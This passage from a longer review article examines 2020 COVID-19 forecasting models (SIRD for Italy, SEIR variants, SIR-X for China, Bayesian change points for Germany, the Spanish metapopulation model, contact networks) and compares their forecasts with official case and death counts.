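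Fanelli and Piazza tested their method on a known outcome. They refitted the model for China using only data up to 19 February, and it placed the peak at the correct time. The estimated susceptible pool was 79,200, 5% below the 83,300 they got from all the data. A fit to data up to 15 February, before the peak, gave a very similar forecast, and they concluded that their forecast of the Italian peak was robust.

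The Chinese test was much easier than the Italian forecast. Cooper and colleagues date the peak of active cases in China to about 16 February, so even the shorter fit used data up to about a day before the peak. By then Wuhan had been closed off for more than three weeks, and the slowdown was visible in the data. The Italian data ended three days after the first lockdown decree, and the authors wrote that the data most likely did not yet show its effect.

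The fits to the Chinese data also weaken the paper's conclusion that the recovery rate is the same in every country. Italy's rate was 0.021 per day, close to China's 0.018 in the fit up to 19 February, but China's rate was 0.035 in the fit to all its data. The model also failed to follow China's rapid recovery after the peak and overestimated deaths there, which the authors attributed to the containment measures.

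### The forecast against the official counts

Italy's Civil Protection Department published the number of active cases every evening. Its bulletins, *Coronavirus* (2020), list 17,750 for 14 March, already above the first forecast's peak. A day later the department reported a total of 24,747 cases, more than the entire pool of people expected to catch the disease. On 17 March, two days after the revised forecast's data ended, it counted 26,062 active cases, exceeding that forecast's peak of 26,000.

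The Civil Protection Department counted 42,681 active cases on 21 March, the forecast date of the peak. Its count reached a maximum of 108,257 on 19 April, and the next day the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported the first fall since the start of the emergency, by 20 cases. Deaths passed the revised forecast of the final total on 9 April, when the department reported 18,279. By 25 June they stood at 34,678, according to the Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, situation report update at 25 June 2020 18.00* (2020).

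| | Forecast from data to 11 March | Forecast from data to 15 March | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the peak | around 21 March | around 21 March | 19 April |
| Active cases at the peak | 15,000 | 26,000 | 108,257 |
| Pool S0, or total cases | 23,030 | 41,300 | 239,706 by 25 June |
| Deaths | 9,300 | 18,000 | 34,678 by 25 June |

The death forecasts look better than the rest partly by luck. In the first forecast, the pool was about ten times too small, but the share of cases that ended in death was almost three times too high, at 40% compared with 14.5% of all confirmed cases by 25 June. These errors partly cancelled, leaving the death forecast too low by a factor of 3.7. They left the revised forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

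A better estimate of the susceptible pool would not have corrected the predicted date of the peak. If the first fit had kept its rates but used a pool of 239,706, the number of cases Italy had by 25 June, it would have put the peak about eight days later, around 29 March, with some 157,000 active cases. The actual peak, on 19 April, was three weeks later than that and a third lower. Delaying the modelled peak to 19 April by enlarging the pool alone would require about 140 million susceptible people, more than twice the population of Italy. This fits Schaback's view that political action turned around the epidemics of that spring.

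### Ventilators

To make their forecast practically useful, Fanelli and Piazza estimated how many ventilators would be needed at the peak. Based on Chinese clinical data, they assumed that 5–10% of people who contract the disease need intensive care with ventilation. For 15,000 active cases, this gave roughly 1,000–1,500 machines, which they rounded up to 2,000 to be safe. In the journal version, they raised the recommendation to 2,500, near the top of the 5–10% range for 26,000 cases.

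Italy already had 2,060 Covid-19 patients in intensive care on 17 March, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, bollettino Protezione Civile*. The number reached 4,068 on 3 April and fell for the first time the next day, Medical Xpress reported in *Italy's intensive care virus cases drop for first time* (2020). Not every patient in intensive care is on a ventilator, so the comparison is rough, but a health service equipped for 2,500 such patients would have fallen well short.

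The assumed percentage was reasonable at first. On 17 March, 7.9% of active cases were in intensive care, which was within the authors' range. The estimate failed because they multiplied that percentage by far too few cases. They had added a safety margin to the medical assumption but took the epidemic forecast as given, so the margin helped less than it seemed to. By 19 April the share in intensive care had dropped to 2.4%, which is why the ventilator estimate fell short by much less than the case forecast.

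### "Fundamentally right"

In May 2020 Carletti and colleagues, including Fanelli and Piazza, wrote that the Italian forecast had "proved fundamentally right". They did not say which parts they meant. The forecast's peak height, death toll and ventilator figure were all too low, and the official count of active cases peaked four weeks later than predicted.

The forecast date is easier to defend. The same paper argues that expanding tests made the reported peak in Italy come nearly a month after the true one. In a SIRD model daily deaths are d I, so they should peak on the same day as infections, and Italy's peaked at 969 on 27 March, only six days after the forecast date. It is harder to credit the model for this, because it expected the peak to come when a pool of a few tens of thousands of susceptible people ran out, and Italy went on to record almost 240,000 cases.

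Carletti and colleagues also write that fitting r, a, d and S0 together, as Fanelli and Piazza had done in March, arguably amounts to over-fitting, because r and S0 are so strongly correlated. They consider the usual alternative, setting S0 to the population of a country or region, somewhat arbitrary, since the true extent of an epidemic becomes clear only afterwards.

### Exposed, quarantined and undetected people

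Many modellers thought that SIR and SIRD left out too much of the disease. The most common addition was a class for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. *The Ockham's razor applied to COVID-19 model fitting French data* (2020) lists the resulting SEIR model alongside SIR among the simpler and more popular models of the outbreak. With E for these exposed people and N for the population, the equations are

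dS/dt = −β S I / N

dE/dt = β S I / N − σ E

dI/dt = σ E − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

The new parameter σ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, so 1/σ is the average latent period in days. The extra class adds a delay that the SIR model lacks. If a lockdown cuts β overnight, people infected before it keep moving from E to I, and the number of infectious people can go on rising for several days.

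The price is that R0 now depends on a parameter that case counts do not reveal. Early in the outbreak S/N is close to 1, and both E and I grow at the same rate g. Putting this into the middle two equations gives (g + σ)(g + γ) = β σ, and therefore

R0 = β/γ = (1 + g/γ)(1 + g/σ)

The first bracket is the R0 of the SIR model. With the German values, g = 0.29 and γ = 0.12, it is 3.4. A latent period of three days makes the second bracket 1.87 and raises R0 to 6.4. Both models give the same growth in cases, but the herd immunity threshold rises from 71% to 84%. A forecaster who adds an exposed class has to take the latent period from clinical studies or accept a large uncertainty in R0.

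In *Epidemic analysis of COVID-19 in China by dynamical modeling* (2020), Peng and colleagues added two classes to SEIR, one of them for quarantined people, and counted deaths separately. Infectious people move into the quarantined class at a rate δ, as doctors find and isolate them. The quarantined class can then match the official active cases, while I counts the infectious people who have not yet been isolated. This removes the SIRD fit's awkward assumption that patients keep infecting others until their recovery is recorded, but it adds the parameter δ, which depends on how quickly a country tests.

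The other new class holds protected people. Susceptible people enter it at a rate α, which represents the effect of public health measures, and never leave. Even with no infections, the susceptible class therefore shrinks exponentially, halving every two weeks if α is 0.05 per day. A model with a positive α always forecasts an end to the epidemic, whatever the other parameters are. That was a fair description of China in February 2020, but in a country that later reopens, protected people become susceptible again.

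The official counts also miss undetected infections. Ivorra and colleagues modelled these in *Mathematical modeling of the spread of the coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), using data from China. Their model puts undetected people in a separate class, so people outside the official count can spread the disease. It also divides hospital patients into those who will recover and those who will die, so it can estimate how many beds a country needs. The model requires the share of infections that tests detect, which must come from a source other than the count of detected cases.

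*A SIDARTHE Model of COVID-19 Epidemic in Italy* (Giordano, Blanchini and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach further, with eight classes whose initials spell the model's name. The manuscript is dated 21 March, the day Fanelli and Piazza expected the Italian peak. The model sorts infected people by how ill they are and whether a test has found them. Italian data were unusually well suited to this, because the daily bulletins listed patients in intensive care, in other hospital beds and in isolation at home. But the model has sixteen rates connecting its classes, compared with three in SIRD, and the bulletins could not include infected people who had not tested positive.

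Other modellers responded to the same problem by removing parameters. The French study that lists SIR and SEIR uses a model with two states and two parameters, and gives both parameters the same values in all 13 regions of mainland France. Because the same two values have to fit 13 epidemics, the model is much less able to fit the chance variations in any one of them. The drawback is that it assumes the virus spreads and subsides in the same way in Paris as in Brittany.

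### Resetting the susceptible pool

All these models produce a single wave if their rates stay constant. Cooper and colleagues wanted to follow countries where new outbreaks kept appearing, so they kept the three SIR equations but reset S to a higher value on any date when the data showed a surge. In Australia, they put a surge in early March, when 2,700 passengers left the cruise ship Ruby Princess in Sydney and went home to different parts of the country.

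They chose the parameters by hand, comparing the curves with the data by eye, because automatic fits had matched the data less closely. Because the single removed class, R, again includes both recoveries and deaths, they needed a separate curve for deaths, D = D₀ (1 − exp(−k R)). This curve adds two parameters, D₀ and k, but allows the share of deaths among closed cases to fall over time, which the SIRD model does not.

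Every reset adds two choices, a date and a new value of S. For the United States, where S starts at 1, the authors reset S to 0.2 every four days throughout May, and it fell to about 0.06 between resets. They took the need for these surges as clear evidence that the US authorities did not have the virus under control. The rising case count already showed this, and a model adjusted every four days could fit almost any steady rise.

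The resets are also hard to interpret. Raising S from 0.06 to 0.2 multiplies new infections by 3.3, but raising the transmission rate by the same factor with S unchanged would have the same effect. On the day of the reset, modellers cannot tell from the case data whether 3.3 times as many people are susceptible or people are meeting 3.3 times as often. The authors' explanation is that infected people mix with the general population and so bring new people within reach of the virus.

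Resets are more useful for exploring what might happen. In Texas, the authors expected about 2,000 deaths by late September if there was no further surge. When they reset S to 0.8 at the end of June, the model gave nearly 5,000 deaths and a second wave that was higher than the first and peaked near the end of July.

Resetting can add a surge to the model only after it has appeared in the data, which is a drawback for forecasting. Using data up to early June, Cooper and colleagues forecast that India would have 330,000 total cases and 7,500 deaths by 30 September, with 700 people still infected. Without the surges up to June, the model would have given 130,000 cases. They warned that the forecast figures were minimum estimates because cases in India had not yet peaked. By 30 September, India had recorded more than six million cases and nearly 100,000 deaths.

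## Adding lockdowns and distancing to the model

The basic SIR and SIRD models keep the transmission rate constant, but people in much of Europe met far less often in late March 2020 than a month earlier. That spring, two German groups published models in *Science* that included this change. A group in Berlin treated the Chinese lockdowns as steadily removing people from the epidemic. A group in Göttingen let the transmission rate drop on a few days and estimated the timing and size of each drop from German case counts.

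### Case counts that grew as a power of time

Confirmed cases in mainland China rose from about 330 on 21 January 2020 to more than 17,000 on 2 February. Maier and Brockmann (2020), in *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China*, noticed that this growth, fast as it was, was not exponential. In Hubei, after a short exponential phase, the cumulative count C followed a power law,

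C(t) ∝ t^μ

with an exponent μ of 2.3 from 24 January to 9 February. In the other badly hit provinces, those with more than 500 cases by 12 February, the count grew in this way from the first reports on 21 January. The exponent there was typically 2.1 ± 0.3, though Chongqing (1.45) and Jiangxi (2.75) fell outside that range.

A quantity that grows as t^μ has a growth rate of μ/t, which falls every day. With an exponent of 2.3, the count grows at 23% a day on day 10 and 11.5% a day on day 20. Each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before.

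A single cut in the transmission rate does not produce such a curve, because it lowers the early growth rate, β − γ, once, and cases then grow or decay exponentially at the new rate.

Infections in the SIR model grow at the rate β S/N − γ. With β and γ fixed, this rate can fall day after day only if the susceptible share S/N does. Infection alone cannot have lowered that share much in China, where about 6,000 of the almost 1.3 billion people outside Hubei had tested positive by 2 February. Maier and Brockmann therefore looked for another process that removes susceptible people from the epidemic.

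They also considered whether infected travellers from Hubei had affected the curves in other provinces. Their model requires only a few such travellers, arriving before the traffic restrictions and just as containment begins. This timing would also explain why only Hubei had an exponential phase, because the epidemic there was spreading before the response began, while the other provinces were already on alert.

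### The SIR-X model

Maier and Brockmann called their model SIR-X. With S, I, R and X as shares of the population, its equations are

dS/dt = −β S I − κ₀ S

dI/dt = β S I − γ I − κ₀ I − κ I

dR/dt = γ I + κ₀ S

dX/dt = (κ + κ₀) I

The terms β S I and γ I are infection and recovery, as in the SIR model. The others are new:

- κ₀ S is the containment of susceptible people. Each day a fraction κ₀ of them stops taking part in the epidemic, because of curfews, closed workplaces or their own caution. They join the class R without ever having been ill.
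- κ₀ I is the containment of infected people, who withdraw at the same rate as everyone else.
- κ I is quarantine, which applies only to infected people with symptoms and comes on top of containment.

The class X contains the infected people who leave by either route, and the authors matched it to the confirmed cases. An infected person who simply stays at home therefore counts as confirmed, which is an odd assumption. A variant of the model that separated confirmation from isolation also fitted the case counts reasonably well.

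As long as infections are rare, containment alone determines S, which shrinks as exp(−κ₀ t). Infections then grow at the rate

β exp(−κ₀ t) − γ − κ − κ₀

Quarantine lowers this rate by a fixed amount, κ. On its own it can slow or reverse the growth, but the curve remains exponential. Containment also shrinks the first term a little every day, so the curve is no longer exponential. In Hubei, the result resembles a power law for about 11 days before the count flattens. The shrinking term has the same form as the growth rate of a Gompertz curve, so SIR-X offers a mechanism for the curve that Català and colleagues had fitted without one.

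The Chinese counts fit a continuing fall in the transmission rate just as well as a shrinking pool of susceptible people. The transmission rate β and the susceptible population S appear only as a product in the equation for infections, so the growth rate would fall in the same way if nobody withdrew completely and everyone instead cut their contacts by a further few per cent each day. The counts are still evidence against a single cut in the transmission rate.

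### The forecast for China

Maier and Brockmann fixed R0 at 6.2 and the mean infectious period at 8 days, which gives β = 0.775 and γ = 0.125 per day. They set the population to that of the whole province, whereas Fanelli and Piazza had estimated a much smaller population from the data. They then fitted three numbers by least squares: κ, κ₀ and the initial ratio of undetected infectious people to confirmed cases. They used only data from before 12 February, when a new case definition added about 15,000 cases in Hubei in one day.

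Their manuscript of 19 February, *Effective containment explains sub-exponential growth in confirmed cases of recent COVID-19 outbreak*, lists the fitted values for each province. For Hubei they correspond to κ₀ = 0.073 and κ = 0.038 per day, so containment halves the susceptible population every nine and a half days. Infections peak when β S has fallen to γ + κ + κ₀, which happens when S is 30% of the population. Containment takes about 16 days from 21 January to reduce S to that level, which puts the peak on 6 February. The manuscript's estimate is 7 February. For the other provinces combined, the same calculation gives 11 days and a peak on 1 February, which agrees with the manuscript.

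In the manuscript, Maier and Brockmann also forecast final counts of 51,000 cases in Hubei and 12,600 in the rest of mainland China. By 28 March the counts had levelled off at 67,800 and 13,600. After subtracting the cases that the new definition had added in Hubei, they found that their forecasts were 4% too low there and 7% too low elsewhere. They had expected a slight underestimate because containment in the model eventually removes every susceptible person, but real people cannot isolate themselves for that long, so some infections continue.

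These errors are much smaller than those of the Italian forecasts, but the task was also easier. Outside Hubei, the counts fell below the power law on 2 February, so the data already included ten days of the slowdown. Hubei was a harder test because its count departed from the power law only on 9 February, three days before the data ended.

A wide range of parameter values fitted about equally well, so the model could forecast well without the right ones. In the fits, general containment accounts for all of the isolation of infected people in Hunan, but only 7% of it in Chongqing. Taken literally, the Hunan figure means that the province did not quarantine patients with symptoms at all. The paper cautions against overinterpreting such values. R0 could also be as high as 12 if the infectious period was lengthened to match, but the model no longer reproduced the power law when R0 was below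 about 6.

They left out each new process in turn. Without the special quarantine, the model fitted slightly less well. Without containment, it fitted only if a very small part of the population was at risk from the start, as in Fanelli and Piazza's model of Italy. In both variants the number of susceptible people falls quickly, and they took this as support for their explanation. However, the confirmed cases do not show whether millions of people withdrew from the epidemic or whether it would never have reached them.

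### Three change points in Germany

SIR-X averages over everything a government and its citizens do, so Maier and Brockmann wrote that it cannot identify the effect of specific measures. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to identify the effect of each of Germany's three rounds of restrictions, which began around 9, 16 and 23 March.

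They kept the SIR equations but let β change. It stays constant between change points, and at each one it moves in a straight line to a new value over about three days. The model assumes that cases are reported D days after infection. Because Germany reported fewer cases at weekends, the team multiplied the modelled cases by a factor that rises and falls every seven days.

The team estimated the parameters by Bayesian inference. For each parameter they first chose a prior, a distribution that gives more weight to the values they thought more likely. Combining the prior with the data produces the posterior, which favours values that were plausible beforehand and with which the model reproduces the case counts. The posterior is narrower than the prior or shifted to other values if the data are informative about the parameter, and otherwise looks much like the prior.

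The early counts determine only the difference between β and γ, so the team used a narrow prior for γ, centred on 1/8 per day, and much broader ones for β. They assumed that each measure would cut β roughly in half, so the medians of the priors for β were 0.4, 0.2, 0.125 and 0.0625 per day. The priors for the change points were centred on the dates of the measures, with a standard deviation of three days for the first and one day for each of the others.

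There is no simple formula for the posterior, so a computer draws samples from it. At each step, it proposes a set of parameter values, solves the model and compares the result with the reported cases. It accepts or rejects the set by a rule that makes accepted sets appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The team ran four chains of 4,000 of these steps. To forecast, they continued the model from every sample, which gave thousands of possible futures. The spread of these futures reflects the range of parameter values compatible with the data and the priors.

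The estimates below use data up to 21 April. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, and the growth rates are the team's own medians.

| Change point | Measure at about that time | β per day afterwards | Growth rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any change) | none | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.51) | 30% |
| 7 March (3 to 10 March) | large events cancelled | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) | 12% |
| 16 March (14 to 18 March) | schools and many shops closed | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.20) | 2% |
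| 24 March (21 to 26 March) | contact ban | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) | −3% |

The team estimated the removal rate γ at 0.13 per day. Infections double in about six days at a growth rate of 12% a day, and in about five weeks at 2%. Only the last drop in β took it below γ, so the team concluded that Germany had needed all three steps to stop exponential growth.

A change in β took about two weeks to show clearly in the case counts. The median reporting delay was 11.4 days, and the change itself took another three days. That delay includes an incubation period of five or six days, a few days before a patient seeks a test, and a few more before the result arrives.

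The team also used leave-one-out cross-validation to check how many change points the data supported. This method measures how well a model predicts each day's count from a fit to all the other days, and lower scores are better. The score was 927 with no change points, 819 with one, 796 with two and 787 with three. The standard errors were up to 17, so the models with several change points were clearly better than the model with none, but the difference between two and three was too small to choose between them.

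This uncertainty affects the conclusion about the contact ban. In the version with two change points, in Dehning and colleagues' supplement, the second change begins at about the same time as the school closures but takes longer. It brings the growth rate from 11% to −3% a day without a separate step for the contact ban.

### Forecasting before the effect is visible

Because of the delay, the effect of the latest measures on the transmission rate is not yet visible in the case counts, so the team calculated scenarios. In one exercise they took the rates from the first half of March, with β at 0.41, and changed β on 16 March. Cutting it to a tenth made the total number of cases level off, but halving it did not, because β was still above γ. Neither change affected the reported cases until the delay had passed. Moving the stronger intervention five days earlier or later changed the total number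 of cases more than threefold.

In *Inferring COVID-19 spreading rates and potential change points for case number forecasts*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) used data up to 31 March, about a week after Germany's contact ban. They had clear evidence of a first change in the spreading rate and were starting to see a second, but the third, expected from the ban, was not yet visible. So they calculated three forecasts. New cases would grow exponentially with only the first change, stay roughly constant with the first two, and fall with all three.

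At that stage, the team expected the decline because their prior assumed that the contact ban would halve β again. They wrote that reliable forecasts were "very difficult, if not impossible".

In the next version, with data up to 9 April, Dehning and colleagues put the growth rate after the third change point at −0.9% a day, with an interval from −3.9% to 1.5%, so growth was still possible. Data up to 21 April narrowed the interval to between −5% and −2%. The decline scenario had been right, but confirming it took four weeks of data after the ban. Because the three scenarios covered growth, stagnation and decline, one of them was almost certain to be right. They were more useful for showing how strongly the next few weeks depended on the growth rate after the ban, which nobody could yet measure.

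### Did infections fall before the contact ban?

The conclusion that Germany had needed the contact ban soon drew criticism. Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models*, argued that the date a case is reported is a poor guide to the date of infection. They used the date when symptoms began. This date was missing for 28% of the German cases, so they estimated it with a statistical model of the time between symptoms and report. They then estimated the dates of infection by back-projection, using a distribution of incubation periods with a median of 5.1 days.

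They did not use an SIR model. Küchenhoff and colleagues described the logarithm of the daily numbers as a line with kinks,

a + b t + c₁ (t − t₁)₊ + c₂ (t − t₂)₊ + …

The subscript + means that a term is zero until its change point, t₁ or t₂, and then increases with time. Between two kinks the line is straight, so cases grow or shrink by a constant factor each day. The data alone determined the dates of the kinks, and a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters determined their number.

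For Germany, this gave growth of 32% a day until 5 March and about 10% a day until 10 March. Infections then fell by about 2% a day until 27 March and by 6% a day until 21 April. In Bavaria, for which the authors had more detailed data, infections began to fall on 12 March. They concluded that exponential growth had stopped between 9 and 13 March, before the schools closed and well before the contact ban.

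The two analyses agree well on the start of the epidemic. They differ most in mid-March, when infections are still growing in the Göttingen model but already falling in the regression. Küchenhoff and colleagues attribute this difference to the reporting delay, which changed over time but which the SIR model treated as a constant, D. German laboratories were near capacity in early March, and some people who fell ill then received a positive test result only weeks later. Clearing such a backlog keeps reported cases high after infections have started to fall.

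*Model-based and model-free characterization of epidemic outbreaks*, a set of technical notes from September 2020 by Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues, refitted the Göttingen group's model to symptom dates. The refit gave a larger drop in β at the first change point and smaller ones at the second and third. The growth rate was now zero or slightly below after the second change point, but three change points still fitted best, and only the third brought growth clearly below zero. The group regarded its main results as confirmed, but the refit no longer supports the *Science* paper's estimate of 2% daily growth until the contact ban.

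The notes also explain why a fall in new infections does not prove that β is below γ. New infections per day are β S I/N. If β drops suddenly, new infections drop with it, because the number of infected people, I, has had no time to change. If β is still above γ, the number infected keeps growing and new infections soon rise again. The team simulated an epidemic in which the reproduction number fell from 3 to 1.15 within a day. New infections dipped for a while, and methods that calculate the reproduction number from the ratio of recent to earlier cases wrongly put it below 1 during the dip.

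The numbers in the *Science* paper imply a dip of this kind. At the second change point, β falls by 40% in three days while the number of infected people grows by about 23%, so new infections fall by about a quarter. At 2% growth a day, they would take another two weeks to return to their previous level. So in the Göttingen model, too, daily new infections peak around 16 March, a week before the contact ban. The two groups disagree more about whether the fall would have lasted without the ban than about whether new infections had already fallen by then.

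Küchenhoff and colleagues were not persuaded by the explanation of the dip. They thought the refit clearly showed that the reproduction number had fallen earlier than in the first analysis, and they doubted that such a simple SIR model could answer the question.

Their own estimate of the decline has a weakness too. They mention a study which found that the share of infections detected in Germany halved between 2 March and 12 April in the main age groups. That is a fall of about 1.7% a day, almost as large as the 2% decline they found between 10 and 27 March. If the study is right, true infections were roughly level in those weeks. The fall in detection would not explain the sharp break around 10 March, when growth of about 10% a day stopped. The symptom dates are therefore good evidence that most of the slowdown came before the contact ban, but weaker evidence that infections were already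 in lasting decline.

### A coincidence in time and a cause

Dehning and colleagues wrote in *Science* that they could "clearly relate the change points to the governmental interventions". The estimated dates match the measures closely, but much of the match comes from the priors. For the second change point, the 95% range was 14–18 March in both the prior and the posterior. For the third, it was 21–25 March in the prior and 21–26 March in the posterior. The data narrowed the range much only for the first change point, from 3–15 March to 3–10 March. With much wider priors for the dates, the team obtained similar growth rates but later change points.

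Even a date estimated without such priors would show only that β fell at about the time of a measure, and other things changed in the same days. On 11 March Chancellor Angela Merkel and the president of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, appealed to people to keep their distance. The media were reporting from the overwhelmed Italian city of Bergamo, and many people had started to work from home voluntarily. Küchenhoff and colleagues suggest that all of this, along with the ban on large events, may have contributed to the turn around 10 March. Because so many measures and voluntary changes overlapped, they did not think anyone could work out the effect of each one from the epidemic curve. They call the link between their change points and the measures an association.

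Their results by age show how hard the dates are to interpret. Among people aged 80 and over, infections in Germany turned only on 25 March, two days after the contact ban took effect, but the ban may not have been the reason. The researchers point out that younger holidaymakers and business travellers had probably brought the virus into the country, so it reached the oldest people later. Many infections in this group also came from outbreaks in care homes, where a ban on meeting in public has only an indirect effect.

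Dehning and colleagues are more cautious in their technical notes than in the *Science* paper. Each of their models contains a possible causal explanation, and comparing the models shows which is most plausible given the data. They write that this does not strictly prove causality. A proof would require running the same epidemic several times with different measures. Comparing countries comes closest to this, but countries also differ in many other ways.

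## Models with contact networks and travel between places

The SIR model and its variants treat a country or province as one well-mixed population, in which a person in Madrid is as likely to infect a stranger in Seville as a member of their own family. People mostly meet the same few others, usually nearby, and some meet far more people than average. Physicists could represent this with a contact network or a metapopulation. A contact network represents each person as a node and links two nodes if those people meet closely enough to pass on the virus. A metapopulation is a set of local populations, such as towns, linked by travel. *Mesoscale community organization governs epidemic onset and spread in metapopulations* (2025) explains that contact networks suit a single community but are not enough for large areas, where modellers use travel networks. Few models combine contact and travel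 networks.

### One day in two linked towns

The best-known metapopulation model from this group of physicists covers Spain. Arenas, Cota and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Modeling the Spatiotemporal Epidemic Spreading of COVID-19 and the Impact of Mobility*. A made-up example with two towns shows how its central calculation works.

Town A has 10,000 residents, 100 of them infectious. Town B has 5,000 residents, all susceptible. Every morning 10% of A's residents travel to B and 20% of B's residents travel to A. Everyone has ten contacts a day, and a contact with an infectious person passes on the virus with probability q = 0.05. One day of the model then has four steps:

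1. People travel. During the day, A holds 9,000 of its own residents and 1,000 visitors, and B holds 4,000 residents and 1,000 visitors.
2. The infectious people travel too. Ninety of them stay in A, where they make up 0.9% of the people present, and ten go to B, where they make up 0.2%.
3. Each place now has its own risk. In A, ten contacts include 0.09 infectious people on average, so the risk of infection is 1 − (1 − q)^0.09, or 0.46%. In B it is 0.10%.
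4. Each resident's risk depends on where they spend the day. For a resident of B it is 0.8 × 0.10% + 0.2 × 0.46%, or 0.17%.

In the evening everyone goes home. Town B now has about nine infected residents, who will start an outbreak there once they become infectious. About five of them caught the virus while working in A, and four caught it in B from visitors. Turning away the visitors would therefore have prevented fewer than half of B's infections.

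The equations track averages and leave out chance. If the expected number of infected residents in a small village is 0.01, the model starts a tiny outbreak there at once, although in reality the virus would most likely not have arrived yet.

### Spain, municipality by municipality

Arenas and colleagues applied this calculation to the municipalities of Spain. They split each municipality's residents into three age groups, up to 25, 26 to 65, and over 65. The model has ten classes, extending SEIR with infectious people who have no symptoms, patients waiting for or in intensive care, and people who die outside intensive care. Only the middle age group travels between municipalities, following a 2011 commuting survey. From youngest to oldest, the groups average 11.8, 13.3 and 6.8 contacts a day, and people in densely populated places have more.

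The team also derived a formula for R_t, the reproduction number on a given day under confinement. The full version adds up contributions from every municipality and age group. For a single population it reduces to

R_t = s Q [1 − c (1 − φ) h] [c k_h + (1 − c)(1 − δ) k_w]

Here s is the susceptible share of the population, and Q is the infection probability per contact added up over the days a person is infectious. The first bracket is the share of susceptible people the virus can still reach. It depends on c, the confined share of the population; h, the share of households with no infected member; and φ, the "permeability", which measures how much confined households still mix, for example while shopping. The second bracket is the average number of daily contacts. Confined people have k_h contacts, all at home. The others have k_w contacts at home and at work, which distancing reduces by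 a fraction δ.

Confinement lowers R_t in two ways, because c appears in both brackets. With the paper's values for adults, and almost everyone still susceptible, R_t is 2.6 if nobody is confined and 1.15 if half the population is. Confining half the population reduces contacts by only 26%, but it also puts 41% of susceptible people out of reach of infection. The team took this second effect from Maier and Brockmann's containment model. R_t falls below 1 when about 56% of the population is confined. The paper's own simulations, which include all ages and municipalities, put the threshold between 40% and 60%.

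The values in the model came from many places:

| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| Population, area and commuting flows | Spain's national statistics institute |
| Share of people confined each day | Official data on the drop in travel to work |
| Daily contacts by age | An international study of social contacts |
| Incubation period and length of stay in intensive care | Published clinical studies |
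| Infectivity of people without symptoms | Assumed to be half that of people with symptoms |
| Initial infections, infectivity with symptoms, two infectious periods, φ and δ | Fitted to Spain's daily deaths up to 8 April |

The team fitted the model using approximate Bayesian computation, which runs the model with many trial values and keeps those whose output comes close to the data. They compared the model with deaths after 8 April and found good agreement. This is a weaker test than a real forecast, because the model used confinement data from those later weeks, which nobody had on 8 April.

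The regional results look even better, with a correlation of 0.98 across Spain's regions between modelled and reported deaths per 100,000 people by 15 May. But the first fit, which started from the cases reported by 3 March, had failed in some regions. The team therefore added infected people to the largest cities of each region in the model and adjusted their number until the results matched the data. The model can thus reproduce the regional pattern given the right starting points, but the high correlation doesn't show that commuting data alone would have predicted it.

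### Forecasts of hospital load

Arenas and colleagues published the model's first forecasts in *A mathematical model for the spatiotemporal epidemic spreading of COVID19* (2020), a preprint posted on 23 March. They forecast that patients would overwhelm Spain's intensive care units from the end of March and that, without restrictions on movement, infections would peak in the first half of April. The team called for a total lockdown. They also plotted the demand for intensive care in each region if 80% of people were isolated from 20 March, and compared it with the number of intensive care beds, which they estimated as 3% of all hospital beds. The projected strain varied widely between regions, which a model of Spain as a whole could not have shown.

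The size of these forecasts depended on clinical values that soon changed substantially. In the March version, 36% of infected people over 65 entered intensive care, compared with 2.6% in the journal version. Most of the difference comes from undetected infections. In March the team matched the model's cases directly to reported cases, but a later antibody survey implied that tests had missed about 89% of infections. A model with too few infections and too high a share of severe cases can still give a reasonable number of patients early on, because the two errors offset each other. The length of stay in intensive care also changed, from 10 days for survivors in the March version to 21 in the journal version, and this change had no offsetting error. The same number of survivors would therefore need about twice as many beds.

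Two weeks later, Arenas and colleagues posted a second preprint, *Derivation of the effective reproduction number R for COVID-19* (2020). They wrote that the model had successfully forecast the overload of the health system and that bringing R_t below 1 required about 70% confinement. Spain's measures of 14 March had reduced movement by 60 ± 5% in their first week, so the team judged them insufficient. Under the journal version's lower threshold of 40–60%, the same measures would probably have been enough.

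### The same early curve on two networks

The Spanish model still assumes random mixing within each municipality. To show what this assumption can hide, Johnson (2024) simulated a simple SIR epidemic on two networks of 10,000 people in *Epidemic modelling requires knowledge of the social network*. People in both networks have five contacts on average. In the random network, most people have close to five. In the scale-free network, most people have few contacts, but a handful of "hubs" have up to 233. Johnson cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of infectious people caused 80% of Covid-19 infections, which suggests that real networks are also very uneven.

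With an infection probability per contact of 0.48, each infected person on the random network infects 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 others at first, and the epidemic eventually reaches 88% of the population. On the scale-free network, Johnson used a probability of only 0.12. A randomly chosen person would then infect just 0.6 others, but the virus doesn't reach people at random. Someone with many contacts is more likely to catch it, and then has many people to pass it to. The average number of onward contacts of a newly infected person is

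⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1

where k is a person's number of contacts and the angle brackets are averages over the network. Squaring k gives hubs a large weight. Early cases therefore grow about as fast as on the random network, and a forecaster who assumed random mixing would estimate a reproduction number of 2.4 for both. But the hubs soon become immune and the epidemic stops after infecting 20% of the population.

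A forecaster who saw such an early peak during a lockdown would credit the lockdown. For Spain that would probably have been correct, because the antibody survey found that only 5% of the population had been infected, well below even Johnson's 20%. His network is an extreme case, and he presents the model as an illustration, but it shows that two epidemics with the same early case counts can end with very different totals, even when the forecaster has the growth rate right.

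After the epidemic had ended, Johnson also replaced the network with a new one and infected 50 more people. This caused another wave on scale-free networks, because the new hubs included people who had escaped infection in the first, but not on random networks, where too few susceptible people remained.

### Why did cases grow in a straight line?

By May 2020, total confirmed cases in several countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, had been rising in an almost straight line for weeks. A straight line means that the number of new cases per day is constant, which in the SIR model requires a reproduction number of exactly 1. Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2020) thought it very unlikely that so many countries had reached this value by chance, and proposed an explanation based on contact networks in *A network-based explanation of why most COVID-19 infection curves are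 linear*.

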